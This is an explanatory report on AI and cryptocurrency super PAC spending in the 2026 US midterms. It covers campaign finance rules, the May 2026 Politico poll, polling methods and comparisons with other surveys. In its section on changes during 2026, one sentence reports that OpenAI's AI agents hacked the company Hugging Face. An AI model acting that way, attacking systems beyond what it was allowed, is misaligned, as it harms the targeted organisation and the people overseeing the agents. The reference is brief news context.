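# The May 2026 Politico poll on AI and the industry super PACs in the US midterms

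## What is a super PAC, and why did technology companies start using them?

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national elections in the United States in which the artificial intelligence (AI) industry had large campaign funds of its own. These funds were super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. AI companies and investors borrowed the approach from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC network, Fairshake, spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections.

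The AI and cryptocurrency industries wanted particular laws from Congress but lacked the public's trust. On 3 May 2026, while the parties were still choosing their candidates, Politico published *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms*. It reported a survey in which 44 percent of US adults said AI was developing too quickly and 45 percent said investing in cryptocurrency was not worth the risk. The article raised the possibility that voters would turn against candidates backed by the industries' money. Judging whether they did requires knowing how Americans elect Congress and what the law lets outside groups do.

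### Primaries and safe seats

A midterm election falls halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters fill all 435 seats in the House of Representatives, whose members serve two years, and about a third of the Senate, whose members serve six, according to USAFacts' *Midterm election definition*. The guide site Better World Info counts 35 Senate seats up for election in 2026, including two in special elections to fill vacancies.

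Each party's voters choose their candidate in a primary before the general election. States hold primaries on different dates, and in 2026 they ran from March to September. *Democratic Turnout Surged in the Primaries* (Goddard, 2026) relays the New York Times' finding that Democratic turnout outpaced Republican turnout in many key states. Even so, far fewer people vote in primaries than in November.

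That matters because most House seats are safe for one party, so whoever wins that party's primary is almost certain to enter Congress. David Wasserman of the Cook Political Report, which rates how close each race is, said that only 18 of the 435 House races were toss-ups in February (Lopez, 2026, *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive*). Including seats that leaned toward one party, 36 races were competitive, down from 48 at the same point in Donald Trump's first term. Wasserman attributed most of the decline to new district lines in Texas and California. Trump had asked Texas to redraw its map to favor Republicans in five more seats, and California responded by redrawing its own to favor Democrats in five more.

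By September the primaries were over, and the reform group Unite America classed 383 House seats, or 88 percent, as uncompetitive in the November election. *The midterms are over. Sort of* (Merica, 2026) reported that just over 9 percent of eligible voters had taken part in the primaries that in effect filled those seats. Unite America campaigns to open primaries to more voters, so it has a reason to emphasize such figures, but it took its list of competitive seats from outside forecasters, and Cook's ratings support the same conclusion.

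Primaries in safe seats are attractive to anyone with money to spend because a few votes can decide them. Suppose 60,000 people vote in a primary with six candidates. In most states the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, so 15,000 votes might be enough. In a safe seat, those 15,000 voters have chosen the representative for roughly 760,000 people. The political scientist Robert Boatright told Axios in *Supreme Court supercharges the death of competitive districts* (2026) that safe seats often go to candidates without broad support in the district, who may owe their win to a special interest.

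### What the law allows

Before 2010, companies and unions generally could not use their own funds to pay for advertisements urging people to vote for or against a candidate. They had to set up an ordinary political action committee, or PAC, and ask people for voluntary contributions. An individual may give such a PAC at most $5,000 a year, and the PAC may usually give a candidate at most $5,000 per election.

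Two court rulings in 2010 made super PACs possible, as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* describes in detail. In January, the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* that companies and unions may use their own funds for independent expenditures, meaning money spent to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. In March, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission* that the government cannot limit what people give to a committee that makes only independent expenditures. Courts had accepted contribution limits as a guard against corruption, and the Supreme Court had just held that independent spending does not corrupt.

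That July, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers campaign finance law, sent advisory letters telling two groups that they could raise unlimited sums on this basis from companies, unions and individuals. Super PACs came out of the two rulings and these letters, without a vote in Congress.

According to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, a super PAC may not take money from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations. It also may not give money to a candidate or a party. It pays for its own television ads, mailings and canvassing, and it may not share certain information about strategy or timing with the campaign it is helping.

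Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) lists FEC decisions that still let candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing and on text messages asking for donations. A Supreme Court ruling of 30 June 2026 also ended the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The ruling left the other restrictions on coordination in place, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination*.

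### What the public can see, and when

Super PACs must disclose their spending sooner than their donors. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, once a committee's independent expenditures in an election reach $10,000, it must report them by the end of the second day after the advertisement appears. From the 19th day until 24 hours before election day, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the report is due by the end of the next day. These rules let journalists follow the industry's spending in the 2026 primaries almost as it happened.

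Super PACs name their donors in periodic reports. Under the FEC calendar for 2026, committees reported on 22 October what they had received up to 14 October, and their next report was due on 3 December. A donor who gave $10 million on 15 October could therefore remain unnamed until a month after the election.

A nonprofit can keep a donor's name out of the public record permanently. US tax law lets "social welfare" organizations, called 501(c)(4)s after the section of the tax code, campaign as long as politics is not their main activity. If such a group buys election advertising itself, it must report the spending, but it generally has to name only the donors who gave for that purpose. It can also give to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as the donor and not the nonprofit's own donors. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports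 that Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network that supports stricter AI rules, does not disclose its donors. Its $20 million gift from the AI company Anthropic is publicly known because Anthropic announced it.

The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, needs the votes of at least four commissioners to issue fines, conduct audits or make new rules, and it had been short of that number since 1 May 2025. By the time the primaries began, it had two commissioners and 195 pending enforcement matters, according to NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing*. The law stayed in force, and a commission with enough members can still enforce it, as Garrett (2025) of the Congressional Research Service points out. But no campaign group had to expect an FEC fine before election day. A Senate committee did not send two nominees to the full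 Senate until 1 December 2026, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*.

### How Fairshake used the rules in 2024

Companies had been free to fund super PACs for more than a decade before the cryptocurrency industry learned how to use them most effectively. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, gets most of its money from Coinbase, which runs an exchange for digital currencies; Ripple Labs, which builds payment systems on them; and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in both cryptocurrency and AI.

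Cryptocurrency companies began by building a fund, and they made it large in large part to influence legislators. By August 2024 they had supplied $119 million of the $248 million that corporations had put directly into that cycle's federal elections, according to figures from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen in The Washington Times (2024). A legislator who knows that such a fund exists can foresee how a hostile vote might hurt their reelection before anyone has bought an advertisement.

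Fairshake then supported friendly candidates in both parties so that it would have allies whoever won. Some of this support went through two affiliated super PACs, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats, whose names don't mention cryptocurrency. Fairshake also spent enough against a few opponents for everyone in Congress to notice. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the same combination of a huge fund, punishment for opponents of the industry's preferred rules, and money for allies or possible allies in either party.

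The advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. They focused on whatever issues seemed likely to sway voters in each race, which makes sense if the sponsor's business is unpopular or obscure. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told Politico that many people do not judge political money until they realize where it comes from, and that being "backed by crypto" then becomes a problem for a candidate.

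Ohio was the site of Fairshake's best-known campaign. Senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, chaired the Senate committee that handles banking law and had long criticized the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 a Fairshake affiliate spent more than $40 million to help defeat him, and he lost. How much the money had to do with it is hard to say. Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the same day, while Brown lost by fewer than four, so he ran well ahead of his party and might have lost anyway. As a warning, though, the campaign didn't need to be decisive. Other legislators saw a prominent critic face a $40 million campaign and lose his seat, and they could draw their own conclusions. (Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026.)

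Estimates of the crypto industry's 2024 election spending vary with what they count. White's *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* puts the industry's total at $130 million, and Bloomberg Government's *Crypto's Political Machine Amasses $263 Million to Rival Big Oil* (2025) implies a similar figure for Fairshake alone. CNBC gives $200 million for Fairshake, which probably includes transfers between its committees. The lower figure is the safer estimate of the money spent on races.

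After the industry's election spending, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, and made progress on a broader bill to settle how regulators treat digital assets. CNBC presents both as results of the spending. That is plausible, but the 2024 elections also gave Republicans the White House and both chambers of Congress, and they might well have passed a stablecoin law without Fairshake.

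People in the AI industry evidently thought the method worked. In August 2025, backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president launched Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, also helped lead Fairshake. The rival Public First network, which wants stricter rules, followed some months later.

### A new kind of group, or more outside money?

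Public Citizen's report *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool 2026) adds up contributions of $5,000 or more from for-profit companies to super PACs and similar committees. It uses "corporate supremacist" to describe committees that put the interests of their business backers ahead of either party or any candidate. By the end of March, companies had given $517 million for the 2026 elections, already more than the $461 million for the whole 2024 cycle and nearly three times the total for the 2022 midterms. Cryptocurrency, technology and online betting companies had given $294 million of the 2026 total.

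| Industry | Its main super PAC | Corporate contributions, 2026 cycle to end of March | Corporate money to that super PAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | Fairshake | $189 million | $82 million |
| AI and large technology companies | Leading the Future | $60 million | $50 million |
| Online betting | Win for America | $46 million | $43 million |

Data for the next three months brought the overall total to $646 million, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*.

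Public Citizen wants to overturn *Citizens United*, and its choice of label makes that view clear, but anyone can check its sums against the FEC filings they come from. A larger problem is that the method counts companies and not their executives, so the table omits the personal gifts of AI founders. It also misses most money that passes through nonprofits, as Claypool acknowledges, so Anthropic's $20 million does not appear. These gaps make the table misleading as a picture of the AI industry's politics, because it mostly shows the side that wants lighter rules.

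The table also shows that some of these industries' political giving is partisan. Fairshake supports Democrats and Republicans, but cryptocurrency companies gave another $56 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. The twins who founded the Gemini exchange put $21 million into a fund that backs only Republicans.

Renacci, who ran against Brown in 2018, told Politico that the cryptocurrency groups were disruptive but "not unique," and "just the latest version of outside money." He has a point about the method, since gun owners' groups, unions and oil companies all spent on elections long before Coinbase existed. According to Bloomberg Government's figures, the oil and gas industry spent almost as much in the 2024 cycle as the $263 million that cryptocurrency super PACs were assembling for 2026.

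In the 2022 midterms, the four outside groups that spent the most were the super PACs tied to the two parties' leaders in the House and Senate, according to The Nation (2026). By May 2026, the single-industry super PACs for cryptocurrency and AI had together amassed more than $321 million, enough to compete with those party groups, and they were willing to spend it against candidates of either party.

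## What did the Politico poll ask, and what did people answer?

Politico's evidence that the AI and cryptocurrency industries had a problem with public opinion came from a survey of 2,035 American adults. Public First, a London research company, conducted the survey from 11 to 14 April 2026. The questions covered AI, cryptocurrency, AI regulation, special interests, the campaign groups, and hypothetical candidates they supported.

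The article by Doherty, Goodman and colleagues (2026) described Americans as "uneasy" in one headline and had another headline, *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas that voters don't fully support*. "Uneasy" and "don't fully support" are fairly careful phrases, and they fit the numbers better than a claim that most Americans oppose AI would.

### Two organizations named Public First

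The research company, Public First, shares its name with the super PAC network that wants stricter AI rules. A sentence such as "Public First found that Americans want AI regulation" therefore sounds like a campaign group claiming public support.

The polling firm Public First and the super PAC network appear to be unrelated. The firm's description of its business lists a London headquarters, a Washington office and a partnership with Politico, and mentions no American campaign group. The firm was polling Americans under this name by October 2020, when it published *US Battleground State Predictions* (2020), about five years before the network appeared. It was also working for Politico before then. Walkden (2025), in *New Polling for Politico on Tariffs*, announced a survey of US adults in July 2025.

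The firm has commercial ties to the technology industry. According to Public First's *Team* page, the head of its technology practice has helped clients including Google and Meta develop policy positions. Any bias from those ties would presumably favor technology companies, but the poll's results were mostly unwelcome to them. The firm's chief executive co-wrote the British Conservatives' 2019 manifesto, and other senior staff have worked for Labour or for American Democrats.

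### How the firm found and weighted its respondents

BeInCrypto's *Crypto and AI Industries Pour Millions Into Midterms* gives the dates, the sample size and a margin of error of ±2.2 percentage points, but does not describe how the polling firm recruited people or adjusted their answers. In its October 2020 survey, the firm questioned 2,004 US adults online and weighted the results by age and gender together, and by state, race and education. It probably did something similar in 2026.

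Weighting means counting some people's answers more heavily than others'. Suppose 30 percent of respondents have a university degree but 36 percent of adults do. Each graduate then counts as 1.2 people, and everyone else as about 0.91. Correcting for education may upset the balance of ages, so the firm uses a method called raking, which adjusts for each characteristic in turn and repeats the cycle until the sample matches the population on all of them.

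Raking can only correct for characteristics on the list. Two women of the same age, state, race and education may feel differently about technology, and the one who signs up for online questionnaires may well be less wary of it. How a firm recruits people therefore matters. YouGov, a larger online pollster, builds a panel of millions through advertising and partnerships with websites, then invites a subset that resembles the adult population. People join such a panel because they saw an invitation and chose to accept it. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) uses a panel that another firm recruited partly from a sample of postal addresses, so who gets an invitation depends much more on chance.

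Public First's method in April was probably closer to YouGov's, since an online panel is the usual way to reach 2,000 adults in four days. The results can still be useful, but the margin of error is calculated as if chance alone had decided who took part.

### What people thought of AI

Politico reported that 44 percent of adults said AI was developing too quickly. Harris and Trump voters are far apart on most US political questions, but 49 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 46 percent of Trump voters gave this answer.

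When asked to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, 43 percent of respondents said the risks were greater, 33 percent said the benefits were, and about a quarter chose neither answer. Nearly half thought AI was likely to eliminate more jobs than it created. This prediction is not necessarily a complaint, since a person can expect AI to destroy jobs and still think it worth having, or think nothing can be done about it.

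The parties agree less on risks and benefits. A second article, Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026), covers Republican opinion in more detail, probably from the same April survey. Trump voters split evenly, with 42 percent saying the benefits outweighed the risks, 42 percent saying the opposite and 16 percent unsure. The ten-point lead for "more risk" among all adults must therefore come from Harris voters and people who voted for neither candidate. Many Trump voters seem to think that AI is moving too fast but is still worth having.

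Trump's voters also differed among themselves. Fifty-one percent of those who did not identify with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created, compared with 42 percent of those who did. When asked to choose, 54 percent of the non-MAGA voters wanted AI to be safe and well regulated even if China developed it faster. MAGA voters were evenly split, with 42 percent choosing that answer and 42 percent wanting AI developed as quickly as possible with fewer safeguards.

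This matters to the campaign groups because Leading the Future argues for light national rules partly by saying that the United States must beat China. Jason Thielman, who used to run the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, told Politico that the industry still had work to do to convince voters of the threat. The poll suggests that those voters include about half of Trump's most committed supporters.

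Some of the China answers probably reflect loyalty to the president more than views on technology. Fifty-five percent of MAGA voters said the administration had done enough to ensure that the country leads the world in AI, compared with 26 percent of Harris voters.

### What kind of regulation?

Two-thirds of adults supported some kind of regulation, the largest share in the AI results. Respondents could say that the government should impose strict regulations on the industry, set broad principles and leave companies to work out the details, or stay out and let the market decide. The two-thirds figure is the easiest of the AI results to misuse because Politico combined the first two answers, which imply different laws.

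A company that wants to avoid binding rules could accept broad principles. If the two-thirds consisted of 50 percent for strict regulation and 17 percent for principles, the result would be a clear win for the Public First network. If the split were 20 and 47, Leading the Future could fairly say that the public wanted roughly what it wants. The combined figure is consistent with either split, so neither side can claim it as support. Middle options in surveys also tend to attract people who haven't thought much about the subject, and few people would object to the phrase "broad principles".

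The combined figure rules out strong public support for leaving AI alone. Trump was pushing to deregulate the industry, but only 13 percent of his voters chose to let the market decide, and about three in four chose one of the two kinds of regulation. Dean Ball, lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were generally not persuaded that no regulation was best, but that Americans did not want to "shut the whole thing down" either. That seems a fair reading, since both moderate and strict answers drew support.

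The answers on who should regulate AI were more favorable to the industry. Fifty-nine percent of Trump voters said the federal government should set the rules, and 24 percent said the states should. Harris voters preferred the federal government by 51 percent to 27. Leading the Future also wants federal rules, passed by Congress and overriding state laws (preemption).

But someone who prefers federal rules might still want her state's law to stand until Congress acts. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, took that position in 2025 when she helped to defeat a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The reported question doesn't distinguish people who share her view from those who would let Congress override state laws in exchange for light national rules.

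### What people thought of cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency did at least as badly. Forty-five percent of adults said investing in it was not worth the risk, even if it could bring high returns, and this was the most common answer among both Trump and Harris voters. Nearly half trusted a traditional bank more than a cryptocurrency platform with their money, while 17 percent trusted the platform more. More than half said they had never bought or traded cryptocurrency and would not consider it.

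These answers are about people's own money. Someone can refuse to buy digital tokens without having an opinion on how regulators should classify them, which is the issue Fairshake spends money on. The AI questions were closer to policy because respondents said what they wanted the government to do.

### Do "most Americans" think this?

Politico described its main findings as pluralities. A plurality is the largest share of answers when no answer reaches half, while a majority is more than half.

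| Finding | Share of adults | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | 44% | No |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 43% (33% said the reverse) | No |
| AI is likely to eliminate more jobs than it creates | Nearly half | No |
| Government should regulate AI strictly or set broad principles | Two-thirds | Yes, for two answers combined |
| Investing in cryptocurrency is not worth the risk | 45% | No |
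| Trust a bank more than a cryptocurrency platform | Nearly half (17% said the reverse) | No |
| Have never bought cryptocurrency and would not consider it | More than half | Yes |

The 56 percent of Americans outside the 44 percent include everyone who gave any other answer, even those with no opinion, so they can't all be counted as content with the pace of AI. A fairer comparison is between the wary answer and its opposite, where Politico published both. The wary answer has a clear but not overwhelming lead of 43 percent to 33 on AI's risks and benefits, and a much wider lead of nearly half to 17 percent on banks and cryptocurrency platforms.

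Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat who wants AI regulation, told Politico that people "don't trust crypto" and do not want AI companies to run them over. Thielman, a Republican, called public opinion on AI "somewhat mixed." Murphy's description fits the cryptocurrency results reasonably well, but Thielman's is closer to the AI results in this survey. Other polls have found majorities concerned about AI, including the 64 percent in an October survey reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

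### Could the lead be an accident of sampling?

If a polling firm draws a random sample, chance will still make it a little different from the population. The margin of error is a measure of how different. For one share in a sample of 2,035 people, it is

1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,035) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The 0.25 is 0.5 × 0.5, the value for an answer that half the people give, where sampling error is largest. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, so about 95 random samples in 100 would land within this distance of the true figure. In the poll, 44 percent said AI was developing too quickly, so the share of all adults who think so might be anywhere from about 42 to 46 percent.

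The gap between two answers needs a wider margin. If the sample happens to contain too many people who worry about AI's risks, it probably contains too few who see mostly benefits, and both errors widen the gap. For the 43 percent and the 33 percent, the calculation is

1.96 × √((0.43 + 0.33 − 0.10²) / 2,035) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points.

The observed gap is 10 points, so chance alone is a very unlikely explanation for it.

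The stated margin of 2.2 points is probably too small, though. It exactly matches the formula for a simple random sample, but weighting makes a sample less precise, because an answer that counts as two people still carries only one person's information. Pollsters call this loss of precision the design effect. The May Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) included it in its margin of 3.4 points for 1,316 adults, where the simple formula gives 2.7. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,596 adults from 16 to 20 April, over 500 more than the polling firm had questioned for Politico a few days earlier, yet stated a larger margin of 2.6 points, where the simple formula gives 1.9.

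If the Politico poll lost as much precision as AP-NORC's did, its margin of error would be about 2.9 points for a single share and about 5.1 points for the gap between risks and benefits. The lead would still be well outside that margin, and 44 percent would remain short of a majority even with 2.9 points added.

The comparisons between groups of voters are less reliable. The AP-NORC poll, which had a larger sample than Politico's, had margins of error of 4.3 points for Republicans and 3.8 for Democrats. With groups of that size, a difference has to reach nearly 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The shares of Harris voters (49 percent) and Trump voters (46 percent) who thought AI was moving too quickly are therefore statistically indistinguishable, which if anything supports Politico's claim that skepticism crosses party lines. The nine-point difference between MAGA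 and non-MAGA voters on jobs is based on even smaller groups, perhaps a few hundred people each, and could be partly due to chance.

No formula accounts for the possibility that people who join online panels think differently from people who don't. If they are more at ease with technology, the public is warier than the poll suggests. An error in the other direction would have to be fairly large to erase a ten-point lead. But a small error could move a figure in the high forties past 50 percent or further below it, so it would be unwise to base an argument on whether "nearly half" is really a majority.

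### Adults are not the same as voters

One of the article's headlines refers to voters, but the polling firm surveyed adults. Many adults are not registered, some are not citizens, and many who could vote do not. In the Marquette Law School Poll of June 2026, for example, 1,213 of the 1,514 adults surveyed were registered and only 827 were likely to vote.

Voters may have been somewhat warier of AI than adults overall. Among all adults, 44 percent said AI was developing too quickly. The figure was higher among both Harris voters and Trump voters, so it must have been lower among everyone else. If six in ten respondents had voted for one of the two candidates, in roughly equal numbers, then only about 39 percent of the rest gave that answer. The regulation results fit the same pattern, since about three in four Trump voters wanted strict rules or broad principles, compared with two-thirds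 of all adults. This is probably because people who don't vote also have fewer firm opinions about AI policy. In a March NBC News survey of registered voters, 57 percent said AI's benefits did not outweigh its costs (The Washington Times, 2026), though differences in wording could account for much of the gap between the two polls.

The poll is a much poorer guide to the voters the super PACs were trying to reach that spring. About 9 percent of eligible voters took part in the safe-seat primaries, which would correspond to about 180 people in Politico's sample. Even if the polling firm had reported their answers separately, the margin of error would have been more than 7 points, and the 180 would have been spread across hundreds of districts, most of which the AI groups never entered.

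## Do other surveys find the same wariness?

Most other surveys of 2026 found more wariness than the Politico poll did. In April, 44 percent of Politico's respondents said AI was developing too quickly. In a survey conducted in late September and published in October, AP-NORC, the joint polling center of The Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, found that 64 percent of 2,140 adults held that view, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The 20-point difference between the two polls does not by itself show that wariness rose over those months.

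In February, two months before the Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans already said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). An Economist/YouGov poll put the share at 71 percent in mid-May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and YouGov (2026) put it at 65 percent about three weeks later. The lowest figure from the autumn is half of registered voters, reported in Gold's (2026) Semafor article *The public wants a say in AI development*. That poll was conducted for a new organization that wants public control of AI. Its founder, Alex Bores, had lost a race for Congress in which the AI industry opposed him.

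| Poll | Who took part | AI is moving too quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults from a random panel | 63% |
| Politico, 11–14 April | 2,035 adults, probably online volunteers | 44% |
| Economist/YouGov, mid-May | Online volunteers | 71% |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Online volunteers | 65% |
| Poll for Bores's organization, September | 1,502 registered voters | 50% |
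| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults from a random panel | 64% |

The differences in the table probably have more to do with how pollsters found people and what they asked than with changes in opinion. If these figures all measured the same thing, wariness would have fallen by 19 points between February and April, then risen by 27 in a month. Nothing else from April looks like a dip. Fox News (2026) polled 1,001 registered voters days after the Politico poll, and 61 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of independents had an unfavorable view of AI.

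### Random panels and volunteers

AP-NORC and Pew both use panels that people cannot sign up for. They invite randomly selected households, so each household has a known chance of selection, as AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) explains. AP-NORC also interviews some members by telephone so that the sample includes people who are rarely online. Quinnipiac University calls random telephone numbers instead of using a panel. YouGov uses a panel of volunteers.

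Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample, because most people ignore the invitation, so these pollsters also need to weight their results. For its polls with YouGov, CBS News (2026) weights by gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote, and AP-NORC also uses the 2024 vote. Weighting doesn't remove differences between respondents and the public on traits the pollster leaves out.

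Use of AI could be one of them, since people who fill in online questionnaires for fun or small rewards may well use AI more than other adults do. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how much that would matter. In June and July, this University of Pennsylvania center asked a random panel whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be positive or negative. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent said negative, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users. Non-users made up about 21 percent of adults, light users 45 percent and heavy users 34 percent.

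Suppose a volunteer panel had only 10 percent non-users, 40 percent light users and 50 percent heavy users. The share saying "negative" would be

0.10 × 54 + 0.40 × 40 + 0.50 × 29 ≈ 36 percent,

while the true mix gives 39. A badly skewed panel would thus understate wariness by about three points, which is far short of 20. YouGov's volunteers also gave answers much closer to those of the random panels than to Politico's. Recruitment may explain a little of the gap, but the questions probably explain more.

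### How wording moves the result

Pollsters differ in whether they let people say they don't know. Pew did, and 16 percent were not sure, while 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, with 27 percent saying "about right" and 8 percent "too slow." The share saying "too quickly" was nearly identical in the two polls. Pew's unsure respondents seem to be people who would otherwise have said the pace was fine or too slow, so a "not sure" option alone would not lower the share from 63 percent to Politico's 44. The rest of Politico's wording, its other answer options or the questions that came before are more likely causes. Fox News warns in its method notes that wording and order can influence results.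 Pew Research Center (2026) switches the order of the first two answers to reduce one such effect when it asks whether AI makes people more concerned or more excited.

Offering a middle answer has a larger effect. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53 percent of 1,202 adults polled from 24 to 27 September said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34 percent said more good than harm. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), people could also say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did, while 39 percent said more harm and 9 percent said more good. The comparison is rough because Gallup asked about society, not daily life, but the middle answer seems to have drawn in most of the optimists and only about a quarter of the pessimists. Quoted alone, Quinnipiac's majority can make AI look unpopular and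 Gallup's 52 percent can make the public look relaxed, yet pessimists outnumber optimists by more than four to one in Gallup's figures and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's.

Results also depend on how a pollster describes a danger. Seventy-three percent of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival." But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll from around the start of June in which only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction because of AI was likely. These results are compatible, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent may reasonably be concerned without thinking it likely. A later Politico poll falls between the two, with about two-thirds of adults seeing at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity,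 according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The title's "terrified" is too strong for an answer of "moderate."

In Quinnipiac's survey, 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." Support for a rule usually falls when pollsters mention a downside, but most respondents did not see slower development as one: 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. A question that mentioned something respondents would mind losing would be a harder test of their support.

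The public's appetite for a slowdown shows how much difference wording can make even within one month. All of these results are from September:

- In the Politico poll, 48 percent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing development.
- In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, 55 percent said slowing development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be bad, according to Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.
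- Quinnipiac's two answers for stopping or slowing down add up to 77 percent.

That is a spread of 29 points with hardly any time for opinion to change.

### What did change during 2026?

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample at two different times. Annenberg came closest. It surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, with 1,241 people taking part both times.

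| Answer | Feb.–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against new data centers nearby | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |
| Washington has regulated AI too lightly | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| AI will affect the country negatively | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |

Only the first change is too large to put down to chance: opposition grew to data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. The share strongly opposed rose from 31 to 44 percent, and opposition among Republicans rose from 39 to 54 percent. Annenberg also looked separately at the people who took part twice, to rule out a difference in who was surveyed. Opposition among them rose by 12.5 points, while their views of AI in general and of regulation barely moved.

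Quinnipiac found the same pattern over a longer period. Opposition to a data center in the respondent's community rose from 65 percent in March to 72 percent in September, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The reasons people gave in March were mostly local, with 72 percent citing electricity costs and 64 percent citing water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). People can oppose a data center for these reasons without having changed their minds about chatbots.

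Annenberg finished its survey too early to measure the full effect of the summer's AI news. In July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face, and in September Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. Quinnipiac polled before and after both events, in March and September, and found little change in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, but a change that small could easily be chance.

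The share of Gallup respondents who said AI does "more harm than good" rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent a year later, though it had been 40 percent in 2023. Most of the wariness Politico reported in May probably existed by February, and the summer's news seems to have added less to it than the headlines suggested.

### Where the surveys agree and where they conflict

In every one of these surveys, whatever the recruitment method, more adults are wary of AI than enthusiastic about it. Support for more regulation is equally consistent and includes most Republicans. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 80 percent of registered Democrats and 61 percent of registered Republicans favored stricter government rules, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (商傳媒, 2026). The poll also found that 62 percent of voters worried that AI could get out of control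 and endanger humanity's future. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) relays Reuters' summary that most voters wanted new regulations.

The surveys conflict on how far apart the parties are. Politico found Harris and Trump voters only three points apart on the pace of AI, and YouGov's figures around the start of June were 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans. AP-NORC's in September were 76 and 54 percent, a gap of 22 points. By then Trump had spoken out against slowing AI down, which may have swayed some Republicans. But that can't fully explain the gap, because Annenberg had already found a 24-point gap in February and March on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. That gap was 22 points in the summer. Most people in both parties are wary, so "bipartisan" is accurate as long as it isn't taken to mean that they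 are equally wary.

People are less certain about who should write the rules, an issue at the center of the super PACs' campaigns. In Politico's poll, majorities of both Harris and Trump voters preferred the federal government. In Annenberg's first survey, 52 percent of adults did too, while 15 percent chose the states and a third were not sure.

### Can arguments about China and jobs change minds?

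People who want lighter regulation tend to see public opinion as mixed and still open to persuasion. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors a lighter approach, told The National (2026) that Congress should act before "fear-based laws" could "poison the popular perception of AI," a worry that assumes opinion could still go either way. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, summarizes the case against early regulation as the claim that it would forfeit AI's benefits and cede ground to China.

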